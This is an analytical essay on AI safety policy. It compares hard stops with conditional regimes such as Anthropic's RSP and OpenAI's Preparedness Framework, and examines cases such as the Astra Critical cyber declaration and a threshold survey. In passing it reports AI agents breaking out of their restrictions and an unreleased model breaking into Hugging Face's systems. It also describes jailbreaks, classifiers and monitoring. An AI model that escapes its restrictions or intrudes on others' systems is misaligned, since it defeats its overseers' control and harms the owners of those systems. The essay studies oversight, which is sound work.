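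In all four versions, a developer can train its model to pass the tests while leaving it dangerous. To counter this, Alaga and Schuett propose keeping the test questions secret, revealing little about the methods and using long tests in which people take part at several stages. A developer could also submit one model and release another. OpenAI's documentation showed that outsiders had audited a different version of GPT-4 from the one it released. Developers that are behind might welcome a pause, but one that is ahead could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors.

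Alaga and Schuett argue that the scheme creates good incentives overall, because the simplest way to avoid a pause is to make sure everyone's models are safe. Developers would therefore invest in safety research and share it with their rivals. This works only if making a model safe is easier than making it look safe, which depends on how good the tests are. Alaga and Schuett admit that the benefits rest on "abstract plausibility considerations", since nobody had tried the scheme.

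### Duties to keep records

Outside testers find only the problems they test for, and a developer's own staff often see the first signs of trouble. But companies that fear lawsuits have reason to avoid putting those signs in writing. As a precedent, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 American case in which Ford's internal communications about risks counted against the company.

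The paper proposes to reverse this incentive with duties that apply whether or not anyone has proved a particular risk. Developers would have to register their frontier models, assess the risks themselves, obtain an independent assessment, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. The law would also protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's records with those of similar developers.

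Under these rules, a missing assessment is itself an offence, and a thin one looks bad beside a competitor's thorough one, so companies are safest if they look for dangers and record what they did about them. The paper calls this the 7D effect, for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". Outside scrutiny is essential because a company that chooses what to publish will tend to publish what makes it look good.

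In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the paper compares, including China, the European Union and the United States, fully required independent assessments, and none let courts compare developers' records. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks.

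The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports such reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy the California law while also keeping its RSP.

Hard stops can also undermine documentation duties. A company's staff will probably write a candid sentence in a risk assessment if it leads only to some extra security work, but they will be more guarded if the sentence would halt the whole project. The duties are therefore likely to produce more honest records where something other than the company's own documents triggers the stop, such as a compute count or an outsider's test.

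### What Amodei asked Congress to require

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not want a hard stop. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. But his proposals for American law include two of the changes that defenders of hard stops ask for: outsiders would do much of the measuring, and the rules would bind every frontier developer in the country.

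According to UA.News and HotAir, the proposals would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Assessors with much the same access as employees would work inside each company, as supervisors do inside banks. If the risk proved unacceptable, the government could block the model through a defined administrative process.

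That power would extend to training, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports. Amodei's request in June was narrower. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the release of models that miss high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", and Anthropic's proposal that month would have given the government authority over deployment. Extending that authority to training matters because thieves can steal unreleased models and developers use them to build the next ones.

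Amodei also considered a limit on compute but preferred capability thresholds set by an agency. The agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. This conditional regime leaves open how to measure capability, but the developer would no longer decide that alone.

One of his measures is a small hard stop. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, apart from narrow exceptions for safety work. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. The agency could lengthen the wait, but the published accounts don't suggest that good safeguards would shorten it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the period is too short and that nothing in the plan would stop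 progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

Other critics doubt that the duties would have much force. In September, Karpf (2026) attacked an earlier version of the comparison with banks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The power to block a model partly answers this objection. According to thezvi, the major laboratories already test their models, so what matters is what happens after a bad result. thezvi also says that companies have so far not given outside assessors the full access of an employee because they want to protect their secrets.

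Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. UA.News reports that one of the lobbyists later promised to revise the draft.

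### Why the line should be firm

Outside measurement and full coverage would improve a conditional regime too, so defenders of hard stops also need a reason not to let developers continue once they have good safeguards. One reason is that people under pressure judge their own safeguards badly. Westover (2026) makes this argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* about safety cases, structured arguments that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The decision will therefore rest on loose judgement while everyone involved feels pressure to carry on, and Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval."

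A hard stop removes the decision about whether to continue, and the more often a company has to make that decision, the more likely it is to get it wrong at least once. Suppose a company must decide before each of ten models whether its safeguards are good enough, and each time has a 10% chance of wrongly talking itself into continuing. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is about 65%.

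Under a hard stop, someone must still judge whether a model has reached a line described in words, so firmness helps much more when the trigger is something people can count. The person reviewing a safeguard also knows things that the rule's writer did not know several years earlier. A rule that ignores the safeguard will sometimes halt a model that was safe to build.

Westover accepts some of that downside. He compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. But a government that draws the line earlier also halts more harmless work.

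A bright line also makes a breach visible. People still argue about how firm Anthropic's original promise was, but a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would clearly break a cap of 10²⁶. An employee who is thinking of reporting it can be sure that it is a violation, and a rival government can't easily explain it away. But a bright line also shows developers exactly how far they can go. They may train just below it, or split one large run into several that each look legal. Karpf's point about bank supervisors also applies, since a visible breach matters only if somebody punishes it.

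A stop can also serve as a warning, and the high cost that discourages testing makes that warning believable. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $500 million to a company that doesn't really believe in the danger. It will publish an essay about the risks, but it won't accept a stop that costs $2 billion. Only a company that values the warning at more than $2 billion will accept that stop.

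Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies this reasoning to countries. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China", while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Being able to resume reduces what the United States would lose by stopping, but it also makes the stop depend on what a rival does, so it isn't strictly a hard stop.

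A costly stop is evidence that a company is sincere, but it doesn't show that the company is right. Inside Karnofsky's grey zone, observers might accept that a developer had made a real sacrifice and still think it deluded. A law that forces companies to stop can weaken this evidence, because outsiders learn only that a company reached the legal threshold, not what it believes. Small voluntary stops are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work, but outsiders could not easily tell how much the company had given up.

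Finally, defenders of hard stops can argue that developers help to create the political climate in which Karnofsky expects a lone stop to fail. If the head of a leading laboratory tells governments that a pause is infeasible, governments have less reason to attempt one. This is why thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Events after Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026, give the argument some support. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea, and the White House accord that followed recommended steps similar to the embedded assessors Amodei had called for.

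It is hard to know how much of this the essay caused. AI agents from several companies had broken out of their restrictions in the preceding months, which would have worried politicians whatever Amodei wrote. President Trump also remained sceptical of slowing down. Alaga and Schuett hope that coordinated pauses would make stronger rules politically possible, but they warn against overstating this effect, because politicians would probably know about the dangers by the time models were failing tests.

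Developers also have an obvious interest in the rules they ask for. In 2025 David Sacks, then an adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that it could write regulations to suit itself. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public. A government that suspects a company's motives may discount its warnings. It would find a stop harder to dismiss than an essay, unless the company was also asking for a law to halt its competitors.

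## The case for conditional regimes

Supporters of conditional regimes also want companies to write rules before a dangerous model exists, but they think reaching a capability threshold should oblige a developer to add safeguards rather than end its work. Karnofsky has argued for two versions of this idea. In 2024 he wanted developers to delay their models if the safeguards weren't ready. By 2026 he thought a company acting alone should not promise such a delay.

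### If-then commitments

Karnofsky set out the first version in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigation Y in place, and must delay development or release if it needs more time to do so.

In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

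This would weaken the motive to avoid testing, though Karnofsky does not claim so outright. It follows from the critics' own illustration, in which a conditional rule greatly reduced the consequences of a bad result. He also expected the commitment to make testing more useful. Test designers would know what question to answer, and a company that predicted when its models would reach the threshold could plan its hiring and research around that date.

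Early warning can save a company a lot of money under such a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards take a year to build and each month of delay costs $100 million. A company that sees the capability coming a year ahead avoids the delay, while one that finds out when the model is finished loses $1.2 billion. Under a hard stop, the company could not continue past the line however early it was warned. But even under a conditional rule, a company that expects never to face the rule, because it thinks nobody will discover the capability, can still save money by not testing for it.

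Karnofsky also hoped that if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, likewise argues that people who think the dangers are remote or imaginary shouldn't object, because if they are right the policy will require no intervention. A hard stop with a capability trigger has the same advantage, since it never takes effect if the capability never appears, but a compute cap would halt large training runs even if the sceptics were right.

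According to Painter, if-then commitments have already led companies to hire more people and spend more on security and safety. Without one, executives tend to see the teams that improve models as essential and security as nice to have. The commitment shows them that unfinished security work could delay a new model. Painter's organisation, METR, advises companies on writing these policies, so he is judging its own work, but he has also seen many of the policies closely.

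In 2024 Karnofsky warned that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In his view, companies would try out tests and safeguards first, and governments could then require the ones that worked, perhaps after about two years.

### What makes a target work

Karnofsky calls a rule of this kind a forcing function, something that makes an organisation do important work it would otherwise put off. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he concludes that a public target does this best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he runs five kilometres faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

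A simple calculation shows why this might hold for companies. Suppose missing a public goal would cost a company $200 million in embarrassment, and it could spend another $40 million trying to meet the goal. If the extra work raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, it is worth 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, so the company does it. If the goal is nearly hopeless and the work raises the chance from 1% to 2%, it is worth only $2 million, far less than it costs. The company also has little reason to do the extra work if it is almost certain to meet the goal anyway.

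If the penalty is a halt costing $2 billion instead of embarrassment, the extra work becomes worth $600 million on the achievable goal but only $20 million on the hopeless one, which is still less than it costs. A harsher penalty therefore adds much more useful pressure when the company can reach the target than when it can't.

### What ASL-3 set off inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's evidence comes from his workplace, Anthropic. He began advising the company on its RSP about a year after it adopted the policy, and has worked there full-time since January 2025, mainly on the policy. He has a financial interest in the company's success, both as an employee and as the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei.

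Karnofsky's better example is protection against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to break its own rules. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make it hard to use jailbreaks to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

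The classifiers then needed support from much of the company. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Anthropic also had to ensure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal only some would have done their part, leaving the protection weak.

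He calls this a partial success and is unsure whether it deserved so much effort. One commenter on his essay doubts it was a success at all. The commenter estimates that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, a small fraction of the time it takes to build a biological weapon. He or she admits to having thought about the question for only about five hours. Anthropic points out that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. They may have followed the RSP's example or had their own reasons.

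The effect on information security was more mixed. Karnofsky reports that ASL-3 led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. Weights are large files, so this limit slows theft. But he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

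Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that weaker standard without the new data limits. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. It reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The reasoning may be sound, but the change shows how a company that writes its own condition can make it easier to meet.

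The ASL-4 security requirement was so hard to meet that it did not motivate staff as ASL-3 had. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky says this work lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 effort.

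These examples support a conditional rule with a delay attached, because Anthropic was still promising to hold back its models when it did the ASL-3 work. Painter's explanation also depends on the delay, since security work can hold up a model only if the company is willing to wait for it. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came instead from Anthropic's leaders having publicly declared the goal. Everyone at the company knew this, so anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to keep up this pressure without a promised delay, though he grants that they are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

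### One policy split into three

The old RSP used one list of thresholds and safeguards to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, to plan Anthropic's own work, and to provide a framework for assessing risk in public. Version 3 covers each of these in a separate part of the policy.

Anthropic now presents its recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans. Three of the four thresholds in the July 2026 text show the gap between the two widening as models become more capable.

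| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
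| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | A strong argument that also covers well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Complete ambitious security projects, record and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | A strong argument that also covers leading states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

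Anthropic says it cannot follow the right-hand column unconditionally while others do not, although it has made some narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. It would like third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration works, with developers free to choose how they show that the risk is low. Such a regime would still be conditional, but no company could approve its own argument. It would also rely on safety cases that Westover says nobody yet knows how to make for a dangerous model.

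The work plan has become the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic publishes nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. However, it no longer promises to delay a model until a goal is met.

An early result is encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who discover them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026 by building an automated system and comparing it with bounties it had run since April. But Anthropic graded the result itself, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product. The Roadmap's influence on Anthropic will be easier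 to judge when a goal conflicts with a release.

The third part requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of the company's released models, and of some it uses only internally, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk (what it adds to the danger from other companies' models) is small. At least 200 employees must receive each report unredacted, which makes it harder for a few executives to hide something from everyone else.

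### A prediction about candour

A Risk Report under the old rules could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky says its writers would constantly have had to argue that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough, and he would not have been excited to work on it. Under Version 3, an unwelcome conclusion does not force a pause, and he predicts that this will make honesty easier. If he is right, developers in general should report danger more candidly when doing so has less severe consequences for them.

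If this is right, Anthropic should be quicker to declare thresholds crossed after February 2026 than it was before, and outsiders who see its private evidence should find little that it has understated. The first test is weak on its own because newer models are more capable and would probably cross more thresholds under any policy.

Some evidence is already available. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. That looks like candour, but securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the new RSP may not be the reason for it. Outsiders have also begun to check the company's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that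 models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public can't fully follow such checks, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Version 3 of the policy removes only the penalty for candour that Anthropic had imposed on itself. Admitting to high risk in a report could still frighten customers and investors, or lead a government to step in.

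### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky himself raises the objection that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish Roadmaps and Risk Reports but doesn't require them to be good. thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and says it rests on trust. Other companies could copy the policy and put much less effort into it.

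Karnofsky replies in part that the old promises offered little extra protection. He does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A company that had made the promise only to look good would abandon it once keeping it hurt the company, and would discredit safety policies by doing so. He would rather companies admitted early that they would not keep such promises. thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to say in advance that it would not keep its promises, but thinks that breaking them has made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

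Karnofsky also expects competition to improve the reports and Roadmaps that companies publish. Outsiders can compare them, so if Anthropic's are good, other companies will feel pressure to match them. He accepts that this pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. He doesn't think a policy's wording could make a company behave well if nobody there cared about safety, because people do not yet understand the risks well enough to write rules that detailed.

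Comparing companies' reports is more likely to improve the reports than the companies' conduct. A reader can see that one report is less detailed than another, but it is much harder to judge whether a company that honestly reports a serious risk should have stopped. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. They are allowed to continue without the recommended safeguards, whereas the commitment Karnofsky described in 2024 would have required the company to wait.

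## Do developers avoid testing for or declaring the triggering capability?

A company under a stop condition has a reason to avoid a result that would trigger it, but showing that any company has acted on that reason is hard. Developers decide in private what to test and what to declare, so outsiders can't easily tell a company that rationalized away a finding from one that honestly found nothing. The most direct evidence therefore comes from an insider.

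### Karnofsky's testimony

Under the RSP that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, a model would cross the CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the AI R&D-5 threshold if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which could have badly damaged the company with little visible benefit to the public. He thought there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked these capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

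He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account is better evidence of the pressure than of its effects, because people usually know when they are being pushed towards an answer but can't easily tell whether the push has changed their judgement.

Karnofsky also has an interest in both claims. He had been trying to change the policy since February 2025, and the pressure is one of his main arguments for the change. The denial protects his employer and his own work as an adviser on the policy. But the admission is more believable because it is embarrassing for a company when a senior employee says its risk assessments were under this kind of pressure. Anthropic has given the same incentive as a reason for rewriting the RSP, but Karnofsky led the rewrite, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

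Some outside evidence suggests that people at Anthropic expected the company to keep its promise. The pressure would have been weak if nobody had. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their systems from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky himself doubted that any frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy. But declaring that it had reached a threshold would have harmed a company even if it carried on, because it would have had to break its word in public.

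His testimony is about declaring thresholds, and he doesn't say that anyone at Anthropic skipped a test or ran one badly. If he is right, the pressure affected what the company was willing to conclude from its test results.

### What developers have declared

Anthropic and OpenAI have declared several thresholds since 2025. The requirements for OpenAI in this table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

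| Date | Declaration | What the developer's policy required |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | Strong protection against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and tighter security for model weights |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats a model as High in biology | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
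| September 2026 | OpenAI declares GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

In the first three cases, compliance was practical for the developer, and the declaration did not stop a product from reaching customers. The required safeguards took a lot of work, but engineers knew roughly how to build them and could start early. OpenAI described its preparations for the High level in biology in June 2025, a month before it declared the threshold.

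This pattern is consistent with both the critics' explanation and honest reporting. The critics would expect companies to readily declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the response is easy to bear. Honest companies would also declare those thresholds first, because the thresholds with the most burdensome responses describe the most dangerous abilities, which models reach last. The list also leaves out any crossing that a company did not disclose. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which a developer had good evidence that its model had crossed a threshold with a burdensome response, and Astra is the first such case.

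### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not fully specify how the company would respond to a Critical model, but it set a default. For each kind of capability it tracked, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. If a model reached that level before the update, OpenAI would therefore face something close to a hard stop, although it could end the stop by specifying those safeguards and controls.

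OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before, from tests only a few days old, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted and otherwise protected its weights, and monitored everything it did as an agent for risky actions. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements and allowed the rest to continue.

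OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was under scrutiny because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as reasons to strengthen its safeguards.

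OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and published some of its evidence. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack on a hardened browser that could run commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

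The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as classifiers and monitoring, to catch the roughly one in twelve harmful requests that Astra still complied with. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company declined to give a release date and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

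OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the declaration and 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The answer depends on when the rule took effect and what counts as specifying a standard. If a model reaches the Critical level only when OpenAI declares that it has, the halt had no effect, because by 1 September the company had already chosen its safeguards and judged them sufficient.

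If being unable to rule out the capability was enough, the rule required a halt on 7 August, and OpenAI stopped only part of the work. The framework partly supports this reading, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, though it doesn't use the word "halt" there. OpenAI could also argue that the controls it listed on 7 August were the missing standard, so it met the condition on the first day. OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in its announcements on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, so it has not explained which reading it used.

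A strict version of the critics' argument predicts that no company will declare that a threshold has been reached if its own policy would then require a halt. The Astra case is evidence against this. OpenAI published its suspicion within a day of forming it, before it had finished testing the safeguards or could be sure how long that work would take. It also replaced a possibly contaminated test with a fresh one, though it could have used the contamination as an excuse to dismiss a perfect score.

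A weaker version of the claim could still be true, that companies declare a threshold when staying silent would hurt them more. OpenAI controlled the standard it had to meet, so it could expect a delay of weeks rather than years. Staying silent had also become unusually risky, because if Astra had broken into another company after OpenAI had privately concluded that it might be Critical, OpenAI would have suffered far more than from a late release.

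Hacking ability is also easier to prove, and easier to sell, than the ability to help with a weapon. OpenAI could not plausibly deny that Astra found new flaws while the company was reporting two of them to the software's maintainers. Companies that defend computer networks want a model with this ability, so some customers will see a Critical rating as a sign that the product is very good. A Critical rating in biology has much less advertising value. A harder test of the critics' argument would be a case where a company found strong evidence of Critical ability in biology and nobody knew how to write a standard that would let the work continue.

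### How Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4

Decisions that a model has not crossed a threshold are more common than decisions that it has, and harder to judge. Anthropic made a much-criticised one in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 about three weeks before dropping its pause commitment. It decided that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.

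thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the relevant parts of the company's system card, the document that reports a new model's test results. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic no longer considered them useful for ruling the threshold out. In one test, the model had to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic had set the mark at a 300-fold improvement, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. It did so with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that helps it use tools and work through a task), which more than doubled its usual result. On a set of 45 hard programming problems it solved an average of 21.24, just under the chosen mark of half.

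Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether three months of improvements to the scaffold and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. Anthropic reported that these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. The system card still described the model as being in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to rule out the capability cleanly.

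Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this went against the spirit of the original RSP, whose commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called the process "objectively nuts" but saw almost no pressure on Anthropic or its rivals to do better. thezvi suspected that the follow-up consisted of reminding five people how important it was not to say yes, but he still believed Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3.

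METR later examined the same survey, with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), completed in April, found that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, the survey would still have shown none of them believing that the model met the threshold. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had to rule the capability out, and even a 10% chance is too high for that.

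METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards a low answer. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening sentence that their answers would help to rule ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-up could have distorted the result even if nobody applied pressure. Suppose four of the 16 employees believe the model could do the job and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, the three who misread the question correct their answers and the count falls to three. The company never contacts the employee who believed the model could do the job but answered no, so the final count is one too low.

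One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR therefore objected to the statement in Anthropic's Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and expected the company to correct it. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. The Risk Report came out with the new RSP, when the pause commitment no longer applied, so fear of a pause cannot fully explain why Anthropic repeated the claim there.

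Despite these faults, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the Risk Report. Its own tests persuaded it, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have that evidence from public use when it made its decision, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the method Anthropic used to reach it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

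### What a positive finding would have cost

Declaring that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold would not have triggered a pause, so the explanation that Karnofsky's testimony suggests for the survey's faults doesn't fit this case very well. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and what it called an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explaining how the company had reduced them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February. That report appears to cover much of the same material, so Anthropic had already done a good part of the work that a declaration would have required.

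Barnett was judging the company by its original commitments, which it had since revised. Employees may also have seen "ASL-4" in the survey's title and assumed that answering yes would have expensive consequences, whatever the policy required. Or Anthropic may have believed that the model fell short. Employees reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing week-long tasks by itself and lacked the taste to find simple solutions. thezvi thought a lack of taste could be solved at any time, but still found it plausible that the model hadn't quite reached the threshold, because it was only slightly above it on some tests and somewhat below it on others.

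CBRN-4 is a better test, because Karnofsky says that declaring it would have meant a pause. Here too, most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. In a trial of creative biology, people with access to the model did about twice as well as those without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Specialists who tried to misuse the model found it helpful for brainstorming and summarising research, but not consistently useful on new problems. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but warned that the margin was shrinking.

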